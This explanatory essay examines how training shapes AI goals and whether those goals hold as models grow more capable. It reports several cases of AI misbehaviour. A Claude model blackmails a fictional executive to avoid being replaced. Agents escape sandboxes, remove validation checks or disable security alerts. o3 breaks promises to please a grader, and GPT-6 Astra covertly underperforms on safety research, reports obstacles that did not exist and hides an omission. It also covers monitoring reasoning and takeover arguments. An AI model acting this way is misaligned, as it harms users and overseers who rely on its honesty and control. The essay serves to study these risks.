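Zador and LeCun are right that AI never went through natural selection, but the people who wrote its training text are products of it. That text is full of misers, blackmailers and people begging for their lives, and a system that learns to continue it might pick up some of their habits. Wolfram himself raises this possibility, saying that AIs might inherit a "drive to win" from observing us, "perhaps also against us". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, is far more pessimistic than LeCun.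 The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports his warning that very intelligent machines could develop "preservation goals" of their own.

Boudry's reply concerns a simulation in which Claude played an email agent at a fictional company. An executive planned to replace it that afternoon. Claude found evidence of an affair in his inbox and threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the plan. Boudry reads this as a model continuing a story in which every detail pointed towards blackmail. Sympathetic colleagues even mourned the coming shutdown as if a friend were about to die. In his view, the same model would have written a love scene if someone had put it in a romance.

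He's probably right that this one episode doesn't reveal a lasting wish to survive. Human writing includes people who give things up willingly as well as blackmailers, so imitation alone doesn't favour any one motive. But an AI that plays whatever part its situation suggests is safe only in situations that don't suggest a harmful one, and many office situations could. At the magazine, the AI might read an angry thread about the layoffs or a note from the publisher about switching to a cheaper supplier. If it then played the blackmailer and had access to email, it could threaten a real person. Boudry more or less agrees. He calls current agents a "hot mess" and says that nobody should give them unrestricted access to their email and bank account. That's good advice, but following it would make it harder to have an AI do a knowledge worker's job.

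### One model and millions of errands

A model with millions of users may seem unable to have a goal of its own. One copy is writing about compost while another helps a student with French verbs, and each task ends when the conversation does. Eric Drexler, whom Boudry quotes, adds that a single AI system may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task and never form one lasting entity.

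This shows that the model has no goal concerning compost, but it could still have wants that stay the same across tasks. A taxi driver goes wherever his passengers ask, but he wants to be paid for every trip. If training has given a model a tendency to please whoever it's talking to, or to finish the task whatever gets in the way, that tendency will appear in both the compost article and the French lesson. It counts as a want because it's stable across varied situations, even though no user asked for it and each copy of the model runs only briefly.

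An AI that wants only to finish its task may still do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When asked about it in Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained them. If he is right, the agents broke into another company even though they had no ambitions of their own, as the 2019 essay would predict.

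### What remains of premises 2 and 4

Zador and LeCun are right that a system can have any level of intelligence without wanting to dominate anyone, so it is a mistake to expect a takeover simply because AI will be smarter than people. Premise 2 is also true, at least for AI that people build and train, as long as "training" includes everything a model picks up from human writing. But that reading makes the premise much less reassuring, because it allows for wants that a model got from people but that nobody chose to give it.

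Premise 4 is weaker. An agent that does office work needn't have an animal's drives, but even without ambition it might seek money or access because they would be useful for the work. The proposed remedies, LeCun's guardrails and Boudry's conditional goals, both assume premise 3, that developers can get a model to want what they specify and nothing else.

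## How training and outside limits keep an AI to what people want

Whether premise 3 holds depends on how much each stage of training determines a model's behaviour. Developers can't directly write in what a model wants, because none of the numbers that training adjusts stands for honesty or for staying within a budget. Companies combine and repeat the stages in different ways, but they usually start by training on human-written text.

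### Learning from human text

In the first stage, called pretraining, developers feed the model a huge amount of text and have it repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word. After each prediction, they slightly adjust the model's internal numbers to make the text that actually came next more likely. By the end, the model can continue a recipe, a court judgment or a ransom note.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the people who wrote all this text had very different goals and levels of skill. Developers don't want a model to imitate all of them. If half the population believes a myth, a model should be able to report that, but it shouldn't state the myth as fact half the time. Pretraining doesn't teach this distinction, because a model predicts text best if it repeats the myth about as often as people do. Pretraining also doesn't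 settle which motives a model imitates. After it, the gardening magazine's AI could write as a conscientious columnist or as a swindler, depending on the text it has to continue.

### Imitating good answers

Next, developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model on them in much the same way. A model that has only been pretrained might respond to a question about roses with five more questions about roses, since lists of questions are common in human writing. After this second stage, it will usually answer the question.

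But any set of examples fits more than one rule. A thousand honest answers to gardening questions fit "be honest", "be honest about gardening" and "write what a careful employee would write if the boss were reading". All three produce the same answers in training, so the examples can't show which one the AI has learned. The rules lead to different behavior only later, perhaps when the AI is handling renewals and nobody is reading.

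Training on a small set of examples can also change more of a model's behaviour than anyone intended. Owain Evans, director of TruthfulAI, told Qureshi in an interview that training a well-behaved model on one narrow bad habit can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. His leading explanation is that the training sometimes changes which character the model plays.

### Training on human preferences

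Most people find it easier to pick the better of two newsletters than to write an excellent one. So developers have the model produce two answers to the same request and ask a person to choose. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that accounts for people's choices. The usual formula goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

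The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If the two answers have equal scores, people should choose A half the time. If A scores one point higher, they should choose it 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, 95% of the time.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) describes r as a hidden "true reward function" behind human preferences, which is a strong assumption. A figure of 73% could mean that everyone wavers, or that about three quarters of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. The formula treats the two cases alike, so a single score can hide disagreement among the magazine's readers. The formula also uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to both changes nothing, so the scores don't show whether either answer was acceptable. Someone who has to choose between two misleading subject lines will still raise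 the score of one of them.

With the reward model in hand, developers adjust the language model to maximise

expected reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence is zero if the trained model gives every answer exactly as often as the starting model did, and it grows as those frequencies differ more. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes the divergence. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model near the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from giving one high-scoring answer every time. Without the penalty, the model might learn to give answers that score well only because the reward model is inaccurate on them.

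This problem has an exact solution. For any two answers to the same request,

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose that before training, the magazine's AI is equally likely to write an honest subject line or an alarming one. The honest line scores one point more, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the 1-to-1 odds of an honest line by e², or about 7.4. The AI now writes the honest line about 88% of the time, but it still writes the alarming one for roughly one newsletter in eight.

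The best solution includes so many alarming newsletters because removing them would increase the penalty for diverging from the starting model by more than it would increase the reward. If the honest line gets a reward of 1 and the alarming line gets 0, an AI that always wrote the honest line would get 1. But its divergence from the starting model would be 0.69, giving a penalty of 0.35 and leaving 0.65. The 88% mixture gets an average reward of 0.88 and a penalty of only 0.16, leaving 0.72. Developers can choose a smaller β, and at 0.1 the alarming line appears about once in 22,000 newsletters, but they then rely much more heavily on the reward model being right.

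The result also depends heavily on the starting model. If that model wrote the honest line only 1% of the time, the same training with β at 0.5 would raise that to just 7%. If the reward model scores the two lines equally, perhaps because nobody compared lines like these, the training doesn't change their relative odds, which were set by pretraining and the examples.

So training changes how likely a model is to behave in certain ways. Nobody enters a goal such as "be honest" that the model must then obey. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can rearrange the mathematics and train the model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The raters' preferences then exist only as changes in how likely the model is to write one thing instead of another.

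The formula treats each request on its own, but in a real network the same numbers produce every answer, so an adjustment made for one request affects others. This lets a limited set of comparisons improve a model's answers to questions nobody asked in training, but it also makes the effects hard to predict. If the odds shift the same way across enough situations, the model has a want in the sense that matters here, a stable tendency. Shifted odds may be good enough for many purposes, such as writing newsletters when only one in 22,000 is alarming. But at that rate, a model that wrote ten million newsletters a day would send about 450 alarming ones, and nobody would accept a one-in-22,000 chance of a model emptying their bank account.

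### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

Some tasks don't need a human judge, because a computer can run a program's tests or check a sum against the right answer. Developers have the model attempt many such tasks and use reinforcement learning to make the steps that led to success more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the direct method can't do this because it learns only from comparisons, while other methods can use any reward, including one a computer can check.

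This stage can change how a model works as well as what it writes. If retrying a failed step or finding a way around an obstacle leads to success, the model will do more of it. These habits are useful in a knowledge worker, but the reward depends only on what the check measures. If the check is whether the magazine's website loads without errors, an agent earns the same reward for deleting the broken subscription form as for repairing it. With enough practice of this kind, a model might come to aim at passing checks for its own sake. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that the company's auditing found models removing validation checks that blocked their progress. It doesn't trace that behaviour to this stage of training, but deleting the form would be the same sort of shortcut.

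### Training on a written statement of character

Companies also use documents such as Claude's constitution in training. They can train a model on texts that discuss such a document, stories about AIs that live up to it, and answers rewritten to fit it. They want the model to learn a whole character, so that it acts well in situations that no example covered.

A model could learn to recite such a document without acting on it, and even a model that acts on it has to interpret it. The constitution's advice to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally rules out "There is a problem with your subscription", but it doesn't settle whether "Last chance to save your roses" is acceptable in a mild October. Writing principles down therefore isn't enough to ensure that a model follows them, and Anthropic has published a method of searching for categories of realistic requests on which a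 model breaks them.

### How far good behaviour carries over

The best evidence on these stages comes from an attempt to repair a failure. Claude models that blackmailed a fictional executive in the simulated office may have done so because training had rewarded bad behaviour or because it hadn't covered the situation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that it was mostly the lack of coverage. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools. When the model acted as an agent with an email account, it fell back on what human writing, probably including a good deal of science fiction, had led it to expect of an AI. In one version of the tests, the model behaved noticeably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is roughly what the formula would predict, since behaviour that later training doesn't reach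 stays as likely as it was before.

They then tried several fixes on Claude Sonnet 4, using three tests in which the AI is tempted to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before any fix, the model did these things 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethical obligations, the rate fell to 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

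A quite different set of examples did equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI, which has no tools and nothing to gain, gives advice. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate went back up to 19%.

The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader audit, whereas training directly on the temptations hadn't improved behaviour outside them. That second result is worrying because a company that trained on its own tests would see excellent scores from a model that was little better than before.

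In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of constitutional training lasted through a further round of reinforcement learning, but that round targeted harmlessness, so it pushed the model in the same direction. The experiment doesn't show what would happen after long training on programming tasks, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encourages cheating. They also tried many sets of examples and looked for the ones that did best on the three tests, which probably makes those sets look somewhat better than they are. The broader audit is reassuring on this point, though it too covers a limited range of behaviour.

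Seven months later, another team at Anthropic was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov's team, which saw narrow results from the obvious repair and broad ones from the advice. Good behaviour can carry over to very different situations, but developers can't yet predict which training will achieve this. They have to test for it, and they can only test situations that a person or an AI has thought of.

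AI can now do a lot of this trial and error itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known failures in small open models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and compared results. The agents never saw the test questions, and one test for each failure was hidden from them entirely.

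The main measure was how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed. If a model resists flattery in half the cases and training raises that to 63%, the method has closed 26% of the gap. The best methods closed 26% of the gap on flattery, 41% on power-seeking, 82% on deception and 96% on exploiting flawed measures of success. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

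The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The result shows what agents can achieve with many attempts and a good test to aim at. The repairs may also have made the AI worse at following instructions. Its scores for this fell for all ten failures, by around ten points for five of them, although each drop was small enough to be chance.

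In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The trained model scored 65% for alignment on an audit of the ten failures, close to the 72% scored by the model that Anthropic released after its full training. This suggests that a weaker AI can help train a stronger one, at least against failures that people already know how to measure.

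The same approach could backfire for failures that people can't measure well. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that handing alignment research to AI could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the AIs doing it weren't trying to sabotage anything. In Chen's experiment, 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Monitoring caught these attempts, and none became a reported result. The experiment didn't test whether the repairs would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and neither did the work on blackmail.

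### Limits outside the model

Besides training an AI, people can limit what it is able to do. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, distinguishes controlling an AI's motivations from controlling the options available to it. If the publisher makes it impossible for the magazine's AI to spend more than $5,000, it matters much less whether the AI wants to.

The editor types instructions after training is over, but they work only because training has made the model likely to understand and follow them. OpenAI describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Perhaps trying to obey, the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications as well and disabled security alerts.

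Permissions can be instructions to the AI or limits enforced from outside. A note telling the AI to stop at $5,000 is an instruction, but if the bank declines any payment above that, the limit holds whatever the AI wants. What the AI wants still affects how hard it looks for a way around the limit, and its abilities affect whether it finds one. OpenAI's agents got out of the sandboxes that should have kept them away from Hugging Face.

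Monitoring depends only partly on what the AI wants. A mail server can record every newsletter whatever the AI prefers. But companies also monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and this fails if a model doesn't write out the important reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's, so his team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. When the monitor is an AI, that AI's wants matter too.

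AI companies also need oversight. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November with four outside organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential material, but it cannot ask Apollo to leave out a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but notes that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

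People can stop an AI whatever it wants, as long as the switch is out of its reach, but somebody has to notice a problem and be willing to act. OpenAI tracks warning signs during reinforcement learning and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off training its next model for at least six weeks, and that in September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. So companies can stop, sometimes at considerable cost. But customers didn't yet rely on these models, whereas a publisher who switches off the AI that runs its magazine may be unable to produce the next issue.

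Commercial incentives and law act on people, so neither depends on what the AI wants. The publisher will rein in an AI that drives subscribers away, if it notices and bears the loss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also make AI companies more careful, and calls this a race to the top. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes the tactic but thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low, and that by racing to build superintelligence the company encourages others to race too.

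A company's own safety rules are weaker than they look for a similar reason. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company means to handle dangerous capabilities. Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which discusses the policy's third version, that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so everything depends on trusting the company. A law is harder to change. According to KTVU, Amodei has suggested legislation that would require risk assessments and testing by government agencies or organisations they license. But legal penalties fall on companies and their staff. A court can fine the publisher over a misleading newsletter, but the fine restrains the AI only if the publisher then does something about it.

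Every limit that holds regardless of what the AI wants still depends on what people want. For example, the bank will decline payments above $5,000 only until the publisher, pleased with the new subscribers, asks for a higher limit.

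## Whether trained wants hold as AI becomes more capable

The publisher could safely raise the bank's limit if the magazine's AI were certain to go on wanting what people trained it to want. But the AI company will keep replacing the model with more capable ones, and those wants could weaken along the way.

Suppose the company trains a new model using a reward model that learned from readers' choices between newsletters. The AI may raise its score in ways that readers dislike, which researchers call overoptimisation. Or it may have learned to avoid complaints rather than to be honest, as the company intended, and start misleading subscribers once it thinks of lies that nobody will complain about. That would be goal misgeneralisation, where an AI behaves well in training but pursues a different goal in new situations. Or it may have learned to do whatever it believes its grader will reward,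 which is called reward-seeking. Subscribers get a misleading newsletter in all three cases, but a more accurate reward model would reliably fix only overoptimisation.

### Pushing a flawed score too far

A reward model only estimates what people like, so an AI's score can rise without its answers improving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far score and quality diverge. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and used the large one to check whether the answers had improved.

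In their simplest method, the language model writes many answers to a request and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. True quality, as judged by the large model, followed this formula:

true quality = d × (a − b × d)

d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the starting model would write. It is the square root of the divergence that developers penalise in training. The AI that always wrote the honest subject line had a divergence of 0.69, so its d was 0.83. a is how fast quality rises at first, and b is how strongly the reward model's flaws pull it back down. A quality of zero means the answers are no better than the starting model's.

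If a is 1 and b is 0.1, quality rises to a peak of 2.5 at d = 5, then falls back to zero at d = 10. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress. These numbers are illustrative. In the actual experiments, even picking the best of 60,000 answers raised d only to about 3.2. Reinforcement learning moves a model much further, and its formula is d × (a − b × log d). The decline is gentler because log d grows more slowly than d.

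Gao and colleagues suspect that quality falls mostly because the AI produces answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on. For example, if the longer answer was the better one in every training pair, the reward model will keep giving longer answers higher scores, and the AI will write answers that are too long for readers. Random error can't explain the decline. If a reward model's errors were random and varied as much as true quality does, about half of any gain in score would be luck, but the other half would still be a real gain in quality. Penalising distance from the starting model didn't fix the problem. In these experiments the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training sooner, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

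The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on people's choices, and found that correcting for length didn't remove the decline. More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the improvement a set of comparisons can support grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. By that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 41%. The distance a model can safely move grows just as slowly. Developers can also combine several reward models, discount scores that look uncertain, or collect fresh comparisons as the model changes.

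None of this shows that more capable models overoptimise more. When Gao and colleagues used a language model five times larger, quality peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between measured and true quality was about the same. But they tried only two sizes, and both models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

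Overoptimisation also leaves premise 3 true in a narrow sense. If the magazine's AI writes 9,000 words on compost because its reward model gives longer articles higher scores, it is aiming at what its developers trained it to aim at, although that was the wrong target.

### Other goals that fit the same training

Goal misgeneralisation contradicts premise 3 directly, because the AI ends up with a goal that nobody specified. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In a setting with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Wanting keys and wanting open chests had produced the same behaviour in training.

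Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect something similar to happen on a far larger scale. In an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that has learned to paint a barn red. It might care about red barns, or just as easily about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Most likely it would have a mix of such preferences that together happen to get the barn painted. A much smarter AI with more options would find better ways to satisfy them that needn't involve barns.

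Their main support for this comes from evolution. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another of the supplements, points out that squirrels don't bury nuts in order to have descendants. That plan would require understanding winter, food and mating, and an urge to bury nuts was much easier for natural selection to produce. Similarly, people evolved a taste for sugar instead of a desire for good nutrition, and the taste served them well until they learned to make sweets. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training an AI also strengthens whatever inner mechanism is easiest to reach. They cite chatbots that seem to have acquired an urge to flatter people, and keep doing so even when the person is at risk of psychosis.

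We can't tell an AI's motive from its good behaviour in training, such as giving a thousand honest answers about gardening. But counting the motives that fit that behaviour doesn't show how likely each one is. That depends on which motives training tends to produce, and the comparison with evolution is less reliable on that point.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that people ended up with a sweet tooth because their ancestors' brains had no concept of nutrition that a desire could attach to. A language model, by contrast, has already learned a great deal about honesty and kindness from human writing before developers start shaping its conduct. Later training does seem to attach to broad concepts like these. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a model that researchers trained to give birds their 19th-century names. It began to talk like a 19th-century person about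 other things too, including a woman's place in the home. Owain Evans and his colleagues found that training on one bad habit can make a model worse in general, so training on a few good ones might make it better in general. Yudkowsky himself was among those who thought this could be very good news. But a few careless examples could affect a model just as broadly.

Unlike natural selection, developers can also anticipate problems. Natural selection couldn't prepare people for contraception before it existed, but an AI company can test a model on a new temptation and retrain it before release. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, worry about an AI clever enough to find options that no tester imagined.

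Another objection is that people still have children, and a species of eight billion has done rather well by evolution's standard. In *A lot of people want kids*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people care about children and families but hardly at all about their genes. If a safe treatment could replace all the DNA in a child's cells with something that prevented every illness, they expect that most parents would eventually accept it, which would be a complete failure in evolutionary terms. An AI that cared about kindness only as indirectly as people care about their genes might likewise invent a substitute for kindness that no human would want.

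This is a good reply as far as human motives go, but the disaster it predicts hasn't happened yet. The evidence from evolution so far is that a rough substitute for the goal can keep working for a very long time, in increasingly strange surroundings, before it fails. That's a reason to worry about superintelligence, but not to be confident that trained wants will collapse.

Thorstad's objection is about the degree of misalignment. An AI that values green tea slightly too much is technically misaligned but threatens no one. A threatening AI would have to be willing to permanently disempower humanity to get something it wanted. Thorstad argues that as systems become more capable and learn from more varied situations, the range of likely misgeneralisations narrows, much as it does in people. A model that has learned from writing on nearly every subject is less likely than a simple game-playing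 agent to confuse keys with chests. He adds that no known misgeneralisation comes close to the catastrophic kind, and that many of the known examples involve very simple systems.

Some of his evidence comes from conversations with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its refusal is a fair answer to people who fear an AI too literal-minded to understand what they mean. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI wants, because a model can explain why something is wrong and still do it. The Claude models that blackmailed an imaginary executive would probably have condemned blackmail if asked.

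The lack of catastrophic examples is also only limited reassurance, because an agent in a game about chests couldn't cause a catastrophe whatever its goal was. A misgeneralised goal can also lead to a lot of damage while staying close to the intended one. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to cut down trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, and then deforested places where they weren't. Still, he's right that Yudkowsky and Soares need to show more than that an AI's goals will be somewhat off. They need to show either that the error will be enormous or that even small errors lead an AI to seek power. The second is the claim about instrumental convergence that Thorstad mainly attacks.

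### Learning to please the grader

Developers can train away a fondness for keys by including settings where keys are useless. A desire to please the grader is harder to train away, because an AI with that desire gives the right answer wherever the grader is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect this desire by changing what a model believes about its grader.

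Researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented news articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader likes double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership likes single ones. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences and never showed an AI acting on them, so neither copy could simply imitate what it had read. If both copies then write code the way they believe the grader likes it, the model puts the grader's preferences ahead of its developer's. The researchers used invented documents because a capable model might recognize a test if its instructions stated these preferences.

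The researchers first tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most tests, but did poorly on the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during a long run of reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training. On average, later snapshots followed the grader's supposed preferences more strongly, whether these conflicted with users, the leadership or a fictional European law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which side the model favored changed much less.

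Nobody cares much about quotation marks, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping its word and finishing a programming task. One copy believed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other believed the opposite:

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
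|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one transcript, which the researchers picked because it was striking, the late snapshot recalled that the leadership treats any broken promise as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader only runs the tests, promised never to use the tool, and then used it. Results were similar on a second task, in which the model could succeed by falsifying regulatory reports.

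The late snapshot had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so they didn't corrupt it. They mostly reformed the copy that came to believe graders reward honesty. Honesty of this kind lasts only as long as the belief does, though a developer might find it encouraging that the model became honest as soon as it thought honesty would be rewarded. If the magazine's AI worked this way, it might write scrupulous newsletters because it thought somebody was scoring them, and the editor would learn nothing from them about how it would handle an advertising account that it thought nobody checked. Ordinary safety tests have the same problem, because a model that wants to please graders should do well on them.

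This is the most direct evidence against premise 3, but it is narrow. It comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the snapshots weren't the version of o3 that the public used. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports that the same test found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. One small replication on a different model doesn't overturn the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

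Flawed tasks may be why training makes some models shift more towards the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Training raised the average shift from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

Cheating on tests doesn't necessarily ruin the rest of a model's character. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find and called it Hacker Opus. It cheated readily whenever something was grading it. Like the ordinary version, it still refused to help with a terrorist plot or escape onto the internet. But the researchers could get it to do these things if they told it that it would be graded and placed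 a grader in plain view. Its trained wants held in most situations, but the prospect of being graded could override them.

### How a habit spreads that nobody rewarded

An AI's habit of thinking about the grader can spread during training if it tends to go along with success, even though no developer sets out to reward it. Suppose an AI considers what the grader is checking for in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If each round of training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate, the habit appears in about 12% of attempts after one round, 41% after ten and 81% after twenty. A real training run is messier, and the advantage wouldn't stay constant, but even a small advantage can add up.

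*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls habits of this sort hitchhikers, and tracks them with George Price's equation for how natural selection changes gene frequencies. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that if developers spread the same amount of computing over more varied tasks, training will favour strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which even a very rare habit can become dominant if training is varied enough.

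The agent in question learned to delete a broken subscription form instead of repairing it. That trick helps only on tasks with a broken form, so the agent practices it less as the variety of tasks grows. It keeps practicing working out what the grader will reward, because that helps on every task.

Thorstad claims that broad training narrows misgeneralisation. He's probably right about crude errors like the one with keys and chests, but broad training may also favour a desire to please the grader, because that desire works on every task. A sincere desire to do the job well works on every task too. The two desires earn the same reward when the grader is right, and pleasing the grader earns more only when the grader is wrong. So the graders' accuracy may matter more than the variety of tasks, and graders make more mistakes on work that people find hard to check.

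It isn't clear how much of this comes from capability. The late snapshot of o3 had been through more reinforcement learning than the early one and was presumably more capable, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. A more capable model is better at guessing what a grader wants, which should help it seek reward, but it is also better at understanding what its developers meant. I expect the kind of training to matter more than capability alone.

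 That is limited comfort, because AI companies are scaling up reinforcement learning to make their models more capable.

### Poor work on safety research

In November 2026 OpenAI reported a failure that doesn't fit neatly into any of these patterns. Its researchers had noticed GPT-6 Astra adding needless preliminary steps to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, which quotes the report at length, a project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days with Astra and then progressed quickly with a different model.

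OpenAI tested this by writing pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items on the safety version and 16% on the other. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about equally well on both.

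Open refusals explain little of the gap. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* reports that the gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI excluded refusals, and 4.7 after it also excluded attempts in which Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every attempt with even a passing ethical doubt. The doubts may not have caused the bad work, since removing those attempts also removes the tasks that looked most dubious. But the tasks differed only in how they were presented, so something about the appearance of safety research made Astra do worse.

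If Astra's desire to be helpful had weakened, Astra should have done worse on both versions, and the comparison with Sol gives no sign of a general decline in effort. Conflicting wants are a better explanation. Safety research often involves things a model has learned to avoid, such as writing attacks or training another model to evade its monitors. When OpenAI told Astra to be careful, the gap grew by 50%, as expected if too much caution was the problem. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research or hiding its abilities, though it couldn't rule out motives that Astra hadn't written down.

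A conflict between helping and avoiding harm explains why Astra held back, but not why it didn't say so. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, said an aligned model would just tell the user it didn't want to help. In one case IT之家 describes, researchers asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left out the reasoning and decided not to mention the omission. So at least in that situation, Astra's honesty gave way when its other wants conflicted, even if those wants were as strong as ever. Its honesty could still hold up well when they don't conflict.

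Reward-seeking may also have contributed. The gap was close to zero at the start of Astra's reinforcement learning and grew to 6 points by the end. OpenAI found that in some tests, one of the graders used at that stage scored quietly underperforming higher than openly refusing or fully completing the task. OpenAI couldn't establish that this grader caused the behaviour, and it also suspected one set of training examples.

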